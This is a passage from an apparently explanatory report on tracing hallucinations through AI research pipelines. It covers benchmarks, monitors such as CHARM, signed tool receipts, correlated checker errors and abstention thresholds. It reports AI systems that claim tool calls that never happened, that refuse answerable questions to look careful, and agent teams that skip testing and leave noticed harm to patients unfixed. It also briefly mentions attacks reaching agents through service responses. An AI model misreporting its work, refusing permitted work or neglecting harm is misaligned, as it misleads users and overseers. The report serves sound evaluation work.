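The propagation rates, from 0.2% to 1.8% of actions, can understate how much errors spread, because they count only actions and an error can also spread through claims. In the misdated Norvik run, the system records the 750, calculates 20% and writes the answer without searching again. The run's propagation rate would be zero, even though the error made the answer wrong.

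A small percentage can also mean a few actions when a run is long. The 20 trajectories that Zhan and colleagues had people audit contained about 155 actions each, so the measured rates correspond to 0.3 to 2.7 actions per run.

A separate analysis traced links between errors, including false claims that followed from earlier false claims. It covered only three systems, because the others didn't show enough of their intermediate work. In the Gemini and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. Salesforce's system had fewer of these errors early on, and more than 40% of its errors came in the last third.

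An early error has more of the run left in which to cause others, which makes the early share less striking. If errors occurred evenly throughout a run, and the chance of one causing another were proportional to how much of the run remained, about 56% of source errors would still fall in the first third. The links between errors are also uncertain because they came from comparing the content of errors, not from correcting one and rerunning the system. The system also has more steps in which to repair an early error, so an error's position alone doesn't determine its effect.

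The researchers think these patterns come more from the design of the systems than from the underlying models. When they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's system, the measure of late propagation barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.7%. This is some evidence for their view, but it comes from only one system and 20 questions.

### Faulty steps behind right answers

Liu and colleagues count a run as hallucinated only if its final answer is wrong. Zhan and colleagues count unsupported steps whatever the answer. The two definitions can therefore give opposite results for the same run:

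| Norvik run | Liu and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Finds no figures and answers 12.5% from memory | No hallucination | Fabrication |
| Answers 20% after misdating the 750 | Hallucination | Fabrication |
| Accurately repeats a false figure that Norvik published | Hallucination | No hallucination |

Runs like the first are common. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 runs by agents using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They divided each run into segments, each with a single purpose, such as checking a source, and had experts mark the segments in which an error affected the path to the answer. They found such errors in 97.3% of failed runs, but also in 36.9% of successful ones. In one successful run, the agent gave the correct title of an essay about the Crimean War without adequate evidence that it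 was the right essay.

A builder who investigates only wrong answers will miss these errors, so an audit should include some right answers too.

The experts marked errors in only 2.9% of retrieval segments, compared with 60.5% of decision segments and 51.8% of answer-writing segments. In the test by Leung and colleagues, about two thirds of wrong answers came from steps before writing. Much of this apparent conflict comes from how the two studies labeled errors. Wang and colleagues did not count a failed search as an error, but they did count later segments that relied on an earlier mistake. If a system fails to find Norvik's 2023 figure and then decides to use the 750, Leung and colleagues would probably attribute the error to retrieval, while Wang and colleagues would mark the decision. The high rates for decisions and answers therefore don't show that most errors begin there.

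### How well models find the first error

Reading a long trajectory takes hours, so builders would like a model to do it. To test whether models can, Liu and colleagues collected 693 runs, 443 of which had wrong answers. Ten annotators with AI expertise reviewed the runs using the correct answer and a reference solution. They initially agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run contained a hallucination, but only 77.9% of the time on which step was responsible. They settled their differences by discussion.

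The models received the question and the trajectory but not the correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, identifying the responsible step in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5 identified the step in 32.7% of runs when it read the whole run at once and in 42.7% when it judged one step at a time, which took more than three times as much text. Its accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of 11 or more.

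Errors in using tools were the hardest to find. In the full results, five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on them, though the paper's summary presents this figure as the best model's score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 19.4%. Tool errors can be hard to see because the text looks reasonable unless the reader tracks what earlier tool calls changed.

Liu and colleagues deliberately made the test difficult by removing every run on which four models agreed. All four were among the models they later tested. Models would probably do better on a normal mixture of runs.

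The annotators also chose their labels by reading transcripts, although the definition requires a rerun with one step corrected. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object to this practice throughout the field. They argue that a label based on a finished transcript can't distinguish an error that caused the failure from one that merely occurred in the same run.

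Other tests give very different scores, largely because they ask for different things:

| Test | Runs scored | Best accuracy on the first or decisive error |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHallu | Wrong answers, with the easiest runs removed | 42.7% |
| TELBench | Research runs with at least one error | 24.1% |
| AgentProcessBench | All runs, including those without errors | 65.8% |
| Who&When | Failed runs by teams of agents | 52.7% |
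| Who&When Pro | Runs with one inserted error | 80.3% |

TELBench consists of 1,000 of the runs Wang and colleagues collected. In one, an agent had to identify a snooker match from a list of conditions. It settled on the final of the 2021 UK Championship before checking all the conditions. Much later, it used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy a condition about the loser. Most models noticed this contradiction but missed the hasty choice that led to it.

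The researchers' own method, DRIFT, found the whole chain with two of the models. It lists the claims the agent relied on, checks the support for each, and traces which later steps used the unsupported ones. On the full test, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy at finding the first error from 11.3% to 24.1%, so the model still missed that error in about three quarters of the runs.

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or wrong. The neutral label is for reasonable attempts that don't help, such as opening a link that turns out to be dead. Once a step is wrong, every later step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on, labeled 81.6% of the steps correctly but correctly identified the first error in only 65.8% of the runs. The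 65.8% includes error-free runs, in which the model only had to find nothing wrong.

The last two scores in the table are from a more recent method, *DeFA* (2026), which used the model GLM-5.2. Its success on Who&When Pro may be partly due to the test's design. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the test was made by replaying the start of a run and inserting a single error, which may be easier to notice than a natural one. On the longest runs in the original Who&When, with 33 to 130 steps, *DeFA* identified the exact step only 17.2% of the time. Many deep research runs are at least that long.

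*FALAT* (2026), another method tested on Who&When, identified the responsible agent in 68% of one group of runs and 73% of the other, but the exact step in only 46% and 29%. If each agent does one job, a builder may not need the exact step, because knowing the agent is enough to show which part of the system needs work. A model's diagnosis can therefore help narrow the search, but it is still too unreliable to accept without a rerun.

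### Sorting failures into types

After diagnosing many runs, a builder can count the types of failure and work on the common ones. Researchers have proposed many ways to classify failures. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes one with 14 types, based on more than 1,600 runs by teams of agents. It also cites a study of 10,000 runs in which a badly specified plan did more harm than no plan.

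The names vary so much that counts from different studies rarely match. These are the closest categories for the two Norvik errors in four of the classifications:

| Classification | Omitted "full-time" | Misdated the 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Intent: neglected restriction | Grounding: fabrication |
| Liu and colleagues | Planning | Retrieval |
| Wang and colleagues | Constraint handling | Information processing |
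| Yu and colleagues | Goal drifting | Synthesis hallucination |

The last row comes from *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The paper separates system-level errors, such as choosing the wrong tool or reaching a blocked page, from task-level errors, such as stopping too early or ignoring evidence.

The distinction matters because system-level errors are easy to count, but their frequency can be a poor guide to whether the agent answers correctly. On GAIA's general research tasks, the agent MiroThinker-30B had a system-level error in 72% of its steps, yet answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find, it had these errors in only 25% of its steps but answered just 17% of the questions correctly. The agent often recovered from a bad tool call by trying something else.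 A builder who ranked problems by how often they appear in the log might therefore spend time on errors that the agent already handles.

Task-level errors differed between systems. GPT-5-mini stopped too early on 75 of 100 questions in one set, while MiroThinker's most common fault on BrowseComp was writing poor queries. Of 100 reports by Open Deep Research, 51 drifted from the user's goal. Step Deep Research drifted in only 7, but 80 of its 100 reports contained unsupported content. The two research systems ran on different models, so the study can't show whether the model or the design caused these differences.

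GPT-5 assigned the task-level labels. The share of runs in which it found no error was usually within a few percentage points of the share of correct answers. Yu and colleagues treat this match as support for their categories, but it could also arise if GPT-5 checks more thoroughly for errors when the answer is wrong.

The choice of test questions can also make error counts misleading. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of successful attacks on agents in a safety test arrived through responses from online services. They noticed that 84.6% of the tasks they had labeled delivered the attack that way, so the figure was not evidence of a particular weakness. Similarly, a builder whose test questions nearly all involve dates will find many date errors, and should compare how often each type of error occurred with how often it could have occurred.

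### Rerunning from the right point

A rerun tests a diagnosis only if it starts from the same situation as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that restoring a saved snapshot did not always reproduce that situation. They saved snapshots at 24 points in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one and continued with a fixed program in place of a language model. Five copies from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

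The snapshots had left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The differences never changed the final grade in this experiment, so checking only the grade would have missed them. To confirm that a saved state is complete, a builder should compare an unedited rerun with the original run, not just with other reruns.

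For a research agent, the saved state should include the search results, the full page text, and anything in memory. The correction has to be made in every copy of the error, including any in the system's notes, as in the tests that change the evidence.

Some corrections require new evidence. Restoring "full-time" to the Norvik plan changes the search query, so there may be no saved results for it. The builder then has to search the saved pages or go back to the live web. If the builder uses the live web, the answer might improve because Norvik has since published a clearer table, so the uncorrected reruns need the same access for a fair comparison.

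Exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on a provider's servers, since its output can vary even with identical settings. The builder can still compare success rates with and without the correction, but this takes more runs. Testing three suspected steps, with ten corrected and ten uncorrected reruns from each, takes 60 partial runs for one wrong answer. That is too many for routine use but manageable for a sample of failures, especially if a model or a person first narrows down the suspected steps.

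## Deciding where to place checks and when to decline an answer

Finding the source of a failure is easier when the builder knows the right answer. A pipeline answering a real user has only the question, the retrieved pages and its own records, so its gates have to work from those. Gates are checks between stages that can stop, repair or send back a stage's output. The builder has to decide which kinds of gate to use, where to place them, and what the system should do when one raises an alarm.

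### A gate at every step

Four engineers at Google argue in *Beyond Fluency* for a gate at every step of an agent's work. They reason that fluent text can hide problems such as a failed tool call, and that a check at the end can examine only the polished result.

One proposal uses different gates for planning, reasoning and action. A planning gate tests whether the system can carry out a sub-task with its tools and budget. A reasoning gate scores how far each step advances the task and has the model redo low-scoring steps. An execution gate simulates an action before the system performs it. Simulation matters most for agents that change files or send payments. It matters less for an answering pipeline, which mostly searches and can easily redo a bad search.

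The paper is an argument, without an experiment. Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline gives it some support, since gates between agents left far fewer injected errors in the final reports. But gates also stop runs that contain no error. If each gate wrongly stops 5% of sound runs, the share that gets through ten gates is

0.95<sup>10</sup> = 0.599

so the ten gates together stop about 40% of sound runs. This assumes that their false alarms are independent. The loss would be only 5% if all ten gates stopped the same runs, and 50% if no two gates ever stopped the same one. To keep the total at 5% with ten independent gates, each could wrongly stop only about 0.5%.

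The engineers suggest measuring how often a gate catches an error and the system then recovers. That number isn't enough on its own, because a gate that sent back every run would catch every error. Builders also need to count the gate's false alarms separately, on runs known to be sound. A false alarm does less damage if it triggers another search instead of ending the run.

Some errors don't need a check because a better design prevents them. For example, CLAIMWRITER drafts only from claims that are still linked to their sources.

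### What each kind of check can catch

No single check covers all the faulty Norvik runs:

| Check | Error it can catch | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for dates and units | Growth "from 2023 to 2024" calculated from figures dated two years apart | A plan that omits "full-time" |
| Comparing claims with sources | A factory in Leipzig that no page mentions | A false figure that Norvik published |
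| Signed records of tool calls | A citation of a report that the system never opened | Division by the wrong year's figure |
| A second model as judge | Division by the wrong year's figure | A mistake that both models make |
| Repeated sampling | A missing figure that the model guesses differently each time | A wrong figure that every sample starts from |
| Human review | Any of these, given the sources and enough time | An error that looks right to a hurried reader |

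Rules use the fewest resources of these checks. In the run that used 750 as the 2023 figure, the two numbers came from 31 December 2022 and 31 December 2024. A program that requires dates one year apart would have stopped the calculation if the evidence stage had kept the dates. The same program could also block comparisons between a count of full-time staff and a count of all staff. These rules work best right after evidence gathering, while the labels are still attached and another search is possible.

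### Signed records of tool calls

A model can claim to have run a search that never happened. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that makes such claims easy to disprove. The program that runs the tools creates a receipt for every call and signs it with a secret key. The model doesn't have the key, so it can't forge a receipt. Each receipt contains an identifier, the tool's name, fingerprints of the input and output, the number of results, the time and a few key facts from the output.

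The model then writes its answer and labels each claim as tool output, an inference, a statement from an outside source, a report that nothing was found, or a claim without evidence. Another program compares the claims with the receipts. If the model reports five results and the receipt records three, the claim fails the check.

Basu tested this on 1,800 invented scenarios in four languages. Of these, 1,200 contained an injected hallucination and 600 were clean.

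| Method | Hallucinations detected | False alarms | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipts | 91% | 4% | 12 ms |
| Trained classifier | 68% | 10% | 50 ms |
| Similarity between claim and tool output | 52% | 18% | 1–2 s |
| Asking twice and comparing | 45% | 12% | 3–5 s |
| Pattern rules | 35% | 8% | 2 ms |

The exact rates are doubtful. The test had equal numbers of six types of hallucination, so the overall rate should equal the average of the rates by type. That average is about 87% for receipts and about 25% for pattern rules, so receipts still do much better.

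The test also suited the method, because most of the injected errors contradicted something that a receipt records, such as a count or the existence of a call. A receipt can't show that a tool returned false data or that the model reasoned badly from true data. In the misdated Norvik run, the receipt would confirm that the system opened the March 2023 report and found 750 in it. The check would catch the wrong label "2023" only if the receipt also recorded the date above the table.

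Some agents run their own tools, which the program that signs receipts cannot access. For these agents, NabaOS fetches the cited pages again, repeats calculations, checks formats and dates, and consults independent sources for important claims. It detected 78.4% of invented sources.

### Following an error across stages

Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, presents CHARM, a set of monitors that run alongside a pipeline and look for errors that spread. One monitor uses a small model to test whether each stage's output follows from the evidence retrieved at the start. Another measures how far the meaning drifts between stages. The third looks for confidence that rises faster than the earlier stages would justify. Each gives a score from 0 to 1, and CHARM raises an alarm when

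0.4 × evidence + 0.4 × drift + 0.2 × confidence ≥ 0.55

With these weights, no monitor can raise an alarm alone. Even at its maximum score of 1, the evidence monitor contributes only 0.4. This should reduce false alarms, but it also lets a plainly unsupported claim pass if the other two monitors find nothing unusual.

Mishra injected errors into 1,500 runs of a GPT-4o agent. The methods included replacing the best search result with a false document, adding a misleading hint to the reasoning, planting false passages in the collection, and deleting words such as "possibly". Mishra reports using 500 clean runs to measure false alarms, but the paper's list adds up to 600.

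| Method | Injected errors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| CHARM | 89.4% | 5.3% |
| RAGAS, which checks the retrieved documents | 41.7% | 4.1% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which samples the final answer repeatedly | 24.3% | 6.2% |
| The agent reviewing its own answer | 12.8% | 14.5% |

In the last row, the agent objected to a larger share of sound runs than of faulty ones, so an objection was, if anything, slight evidence that the answer was right.

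CHARM's 5.3% false-alarm rate applies to whole runs, not to each stage. If false alarms at the five stages were independent, the rate would be only about 1% per stage, so frequent checks don't have to stop 40% of sound runs. But most of the runs in the test were faulty, so a larger share of the alarms were correct than would be if errors were rarer. If 100 of every 1,000 runs in real use contained an error, CHARM would raise about 89 correct alarms and 48 false ones at the same rates, so roughly a third of its alarms would be false.

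After an alarm, CHARM chooses among four repairs:

| Repair | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search again with a new query | 88.4% | About 0.3 seconds |
| Check a stage again if its confidence is low | 74.1% | 0.04 seconds per stage |
| Ask a separate verification agent | 95.2% | Twice the computing |
| Go back to the last sound stage and rerun | 91.7% | 1.8 times the computing |

The verification agent gets only the question and the disputed claim, runs on a different model, and searches a separate copy of Wikipedia. This separation is a good idea for any second checker. But an encyclopedia probably wouldn't contain the answer to a question about one company's staff, so the builder would need another trusted source.

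Injected errors seem easier to catch than natural ones. CHARM flagged every injected error before the final output, but only 38 of 50 wrong answers that the agent produced without interference. The 12 it missed arose while the agent was writing the final answer. Another test added three false but closely related documents to each run, and detection fell from 91.2% to 84.1% while false alarms rose to 7.8%. A pipeline with monitors like these still needs to compare the written answer with its sources.

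### Asking the same question ten times

Repeated sampling needs no sources, only a measure of how much the answers differ. The difficulty is that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues therefore group the answers by meaning before measuring anything. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model decides. Semantic entropy is the spread over these groups. In its simplest form, it is

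*SE* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>*

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of answers in group *i*. Suppose that a model answers the Norvik question ten times, giving 12.5% five times, 11.1% three times and 20% twice. Then

*SE* = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with ten different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30.

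Farquhar's team tested the method on five sets of questions with models from 2023, drawing ten answers to each question. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% without the grouping by meaning. The grouping can fail, for example when it treats "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers. The researchers withheld the source passages to make the questions harder, so the results don't show how well the method works in a pipeline that has retrieved documents.

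In a pipeline, the result depends on where the sampling starts. Suppose the evidence stage has wrongly labeled 750 as the 2023 figure, and the system samples the reasoning stage ten times. Every sample receives 750 and 900 and answers 20%. The entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. More samples won't help, because the error is in the input they share.

Starting each sample from the user's question lets the error vary between runs. If six full runs find the right figure and four find the old report, the entropy of the answers is 0.67. This method takes ten full runs for one answer, and it misses the error if the search engine ranks the old report first every time.

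A model can also repeat an error that its input did not cause. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected wrong answers that four small models repeated in all 15 extra samples. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 at detecting these errors, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for wrong answers that varied. In two model families, the varying errors became much rarer as the models got larger, but the repeated errors did not. If this continues, sampling will catch a smaller share of errors as models grow.

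A different model can help detect errors that one model makes consistently. When one of the models repeated an error in every sample, a larger model from another family consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues used a second model's internal activity to judge the first model's answers, which improved detection in every case they tested.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

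Other research is less encouraging about second models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. This result is consistent with Tan's 9.6% because Kim's figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, with a short list of possible errors, while Tan's also covers questions that the second model got right.

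The amount of overlap matters a great deal. Suppose that one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their mistakes are independent, both accept 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of false claims. If the second checker's mistakes are all among the first one's, both accept 5%, ten times as many. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

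*P*(both accept) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ √[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)]

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. They measured correlations with simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one kind of classifier, the average was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. In the example, changing to another family would therefore lower the shared misses from about 2.9% to 2.2%. Keeping the family and halving the second checker's error rate to 2.5% would lower them further, to about 1.9%.

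Mixing families had a small and inconsistent benefit. Shared acceptance of false claims fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. A builder should therefore choose a checker mainly for its accuracy on the kind of claim the pipeline handles, and give less weight to whether it comes from a different family.

Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a way to test checkers without knowing the right answers. The system gives each checker a claim and its opposite, such as "the 750 is for 2023" and "the 750 is for another year". A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But a checker that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one gets both wrong and still passes, so passing is only weak evidence that a checker is reliable.

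Large panels of models don't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, which is close to the job of checking a claim against a source. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that the panel was worth is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

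The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On a second set of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. People disagree on many of the questions, so the models would probably do better on plain facts about staff numbers.

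The human annotators were more independent than the models, equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes by the same kind of calculation. This is a reason to have a person check the most important cases, even when several models agree. The person should see the original page but not the models' verdicts.

A different type of automated judge may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a specialized decision model.

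### When nobody checks the whole

A checker can also miss an error it would recognize, because looking for it is another agent's job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favor safety. Each team had one manager and eight coders, with each coder responsible for one part.

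With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix harm they noticed, a pattern the researchers call diffusion of responsibility. On this task, differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap.

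They then tried to close the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, whether the reviewers were dedicated agents, fellow coders or the manager. Telling reviewers to look for safety problems did not reliably help either. A group chat helped somewhat with two models. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better, though unevenly. The most reliable approach combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

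These experiments used only Claude models and covered software and consulting proposals, not question answering. The link between responsibility and safety was weaker in a second software task, a news recommender. The comparison with a pipeline is still useful because, in the misdated Norvik run, neither the reasoning stage nor the writing stage is instructed to check which year the 750 belongs to. A builder could give one agent the user's question, a list of its restrictions and all the retrieved pages, and let it send the work back to any stage. Nobody seems to have tested whether this reduces hallucination as much as it improved safety in the software tasks.

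### When to decline

If the system can't repair an error, it has to choose between a doubtful answer and none. The right choice depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong answer cost *c*, and declining be worth 0. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it is worth on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

This is above zero when *p* + *pc* > *c*, so the system should answer only if

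*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |

The first row matches the scoring in most tests of language models. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions of each question, along with the matching penalty. For a threshold *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), which is the same rule in another form. (Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

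Declining can inconvenience users, who may have to look up the answer themselves. If declining carries a penalty *d* for this, the threshold falls to (*c* − *d*)/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 4 and *d* = 0.5, it is 70% instead of 80%. Without a penalty for declining, a system can look careful by refusing nearly everything, like the ones in DeepHalluBench that reported no answer to questions that had one.

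The rule also applies after a gate flags a run. Take the earlier example, in which the evidence stage misdates the 750 in 4% of runs. The final answer is right in 90% of the runs with correct evidence and 35% of those with the error. Suppose a gate catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs. Out of 1,000 runs, it flags 36 with the error and 48 without it. If the system answered all 84 anyway, about 56 answers (66%) would be right. With *c* = 4, the system should search again or decline. With *c* = 1, it should answer, preferably with a warning.

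Models don't apply such thresholds by themselves. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B, without instructions about a threshold, became more likely to decline than to answer only when its confidence fell below 38.6%. That threshold would suit a penalty of about 0.6 for a wrong answer, but it is far too low for a medical or financial question. Setting a threshold in the prompt or in training gives the model an incentive to decline, but as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, it doesn't ensure that the model's confidence matches its real chance of being right.

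### Confidence that ignores earlier stages

The probability in the rule has to cover the whole pipeline. A reasoning stage that receives 750 and 900 can assign a probability near 1 to 20% growth, which is correct for those figures. But that probability reflects only the calculation and doesn't account for the chance that a figure comes from the wrong year.

Suppose that the plan is right in 95% of runs. When the plan is right, the evidence is right 80% of the time, and when both are right, so is the reasoning 98% of the time. If no later stage repairs an early error, the chance of a right answer is

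0.95 × 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.745

A system that used only the last stage's 98% would answer every question, since 98% is well above the 80% threshold for *c* = 4. It would expect to gain 0.98 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.90 per question but would actually lose about 0.28, so declining every question would be better.

*Beyond Fluency* suggests passing uncertainty from stage to stage and scoring a run by its least certain stage. Scoring by the least certain stage is simple and much better than using the last stage alone, but here it gives 80%, which is still too high because the lowest probability is correct only if the other stages never fail when the least certain one succeeds.

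Doubt can also disappear from the text between stages. The evidence stage might write "possibly 750 in 2023", and the notes might shorten this to "750 in 2023", which leaves the next stage with no sign that the figure is uncertain. Mishra's injected errors included deletions of this kind. CHARM's confidence monitor, used alone on one set of questions, caught only 38.3% of all injected errors, so it's safer to keep the doubt than to try to detect its loss. The system can store a confidence value with each figure's date and source, and a program can combine the confidence values before the answer goes out.

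This also lets the system decline one claim and keep the rest. If the 2024 figure is well supported but the 2023 figure is not, the system can report that Norvik had 900 full-time staff in Germany in 2024 and say that it couldn't find a reliable figure for 2023. The user doesn't get a percentage but knows which number to look for.

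## Deciding how much to trust the final answer

A system that withholds a doubtful figure still leaves its reader to decide about the claims it does make. A user who reads that Norvik's full-time workforce in Germany grew by 12.5% can accept the number, check it or ignore it, usually without knowing how the system arrived at it. The case for caution is a short argument:

1. The final answer depends on every stage of the pipeline.
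2. The reader usually sees only the last stage.
3. Fluent writing doesn't reveal an error from an earlier stage.
4. So a good record at one stage, such as sound arithmetic or accurate citations, doesn't vouch for the whole answer.

### How far the argument holds

A pipeline with redundant evidence can be more reliable than the product rule implies, because it doesn't need every page it reads to be right. If the system finds Norvik's 2023 headcount in both the staff report and a public register, a misdated 750 from one will conflict with the 800 from the other. If each source were independently wrong 5% of the time, both would be wrong only 0.25% of the time.

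Redundant sources don't protect the plan, though. If the plan omits "full-time", a second source will confirm the wrong figure. Sources may also copy one another. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models a summary that reports whatever most papers on a question conclude. Some papers take their answer from an AI system, and the rest are careful work that is right with probability *q*, where *q* is more than one half. When the AI system is wrong, the majority is still right only if the share of papers that copied it is below

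1 − 1/(2*q*)

With *q* = 0.8, the limit is 37.5%. Above that limit, the summary is right only when the AI system is right, however many papers there are. So the answer depends on every step that has no independent backup, which is a weaker claim than the argument's first premise.

Links to the sources give a reader access to more information than the last stage had. Readers also have an advantage over any automatic gate because they know what they meant to ask. Someone who wanted to know about full-time staff may notice that the answer says only "workforce". But the links help only readers who open them, and they lead only to pages the system cited, so they won't reveal a better page that it left out.

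There is good evidence that people find it hard to spot errors in fluent text. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or a drug dose. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day, and an acceleration calculated by multiplying force by mass instead of dividing. On a five-point scale for accuracy, people rated the correct answers 3.78 and the wrong ones 3.63.

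A hidden error may not matter, however, because pipelines often reach right answers through faulty steps. Wang and colleagues found significant errors in more than a third of successful runs. If the model recalled 12.5% from memory and happened to be right, the faulty step doesn't affect a reader who needs only that number. It does matter if the reader trusts the next answer because this one was right, since the model's memory may be out of date by then.

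A different objection to the conclusion is that readers don't need to know about stages if the system is accurate enough on average. This seems right, but it doesn't conflict with the conclusion, which concerns records at a single stage. If a system has answered 961 of 1,000 similar questions correctly, that record covers the whole pipeline and already includes the failures of every stage.

The difficulty is deciding which questions count as "similar". Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 questions are simple lookups, which the system gets right 99% of the time, and 100 require two correctly dated figures, which it gets right 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 96.1%, but someone asking the Norvik question should expect 70%.

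### A claim, an answer and a system

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, borrow a definition of trust from the philosopher Annette Baier, for whom trusting someone involves monitoring them less. On this definition, deciding how much to trust an answer means deciding how much of it to leave unchecked. It helps to know what the trust is in:

| Trust in | What the reader accepts | What would justify it |
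|---|---|---|
| A claim | This statement is true | A passage in a reliable source |
| An answer | It addresses the question, its claims are true and nothing decisive is missing | A check of the decisive claims and of what the answer left out |
| A system | Its future answers to similar questions will usually be right | Its record on a random sample of such questions |

In the run that misdated the figure of 750, the claim that Norvik had 900 full-time staff in 2024 is true, but the answer of 20% is wrong. You also can't be sure from a system's overall quality whether a particular claim is true or a particular answer is good.

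Researchers who use AI tools seem to learn this from experience. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 11 of 15 participants didn't develop stable trust in the tools and had to re-establish it by checking. One participant said of an irrelevant reference, "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection."

### What one false claim reveals

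A single check can still change what a reader should expect from the rest of a system's claims. Suppose that 80% of systems get 1% of their claims wrong, and the other 20% get 20% wrong. A reader who doesn't know which kind of system produced an answer should expect an error rate of

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.048

or 4.8%. The reader picks one claim at random, checks it and finds that it is false. The chance that the system is one of the bad ones rises from 20% to

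(0.2 × 0.20) / 0.048 = 0.833

so the expected error rate for the remaining claims is

0.167 × 0.01 + 0.833 × 0.20 = 0.168

One false claim has raised the expected rate of false claims from 4.8% to 16.8%. If the claim had been true, the rate would have fallen only to 4.2%, because most claims from the bad systems are also true. Lowering it to about 1.5% would have taken ten true claims in a row.

People react in a similarly lopsided way. Warren and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot had been right. Among those who had seen some indication of the chatbot's confidence, trust then rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale for correct answers and fell by 1.42 for wrong ones. The researchers compare this to "algorithm aversion", the tendency to lose trust in an algorithm quickly after seeing it make mistakes. In the example above, however, a sharp loss of trust is the correct response,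 not a bias.

How much one false claim should lower a reader's trust in the rest of a report depends on how much error rates differ between systems. If every system had an error rate of 4.8%, finding one false claim would reveal nothing about the others. It also depends on how the reader chose the claim. Finding an error in the most suspicious sentence reveals less about the rest than finding one in a randomly chosen sentence, because suspicious sentences are wrong more often.

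The cause matters too. One misdated figure can make several later claims false, while a paragraph that came from other pages may be fine.

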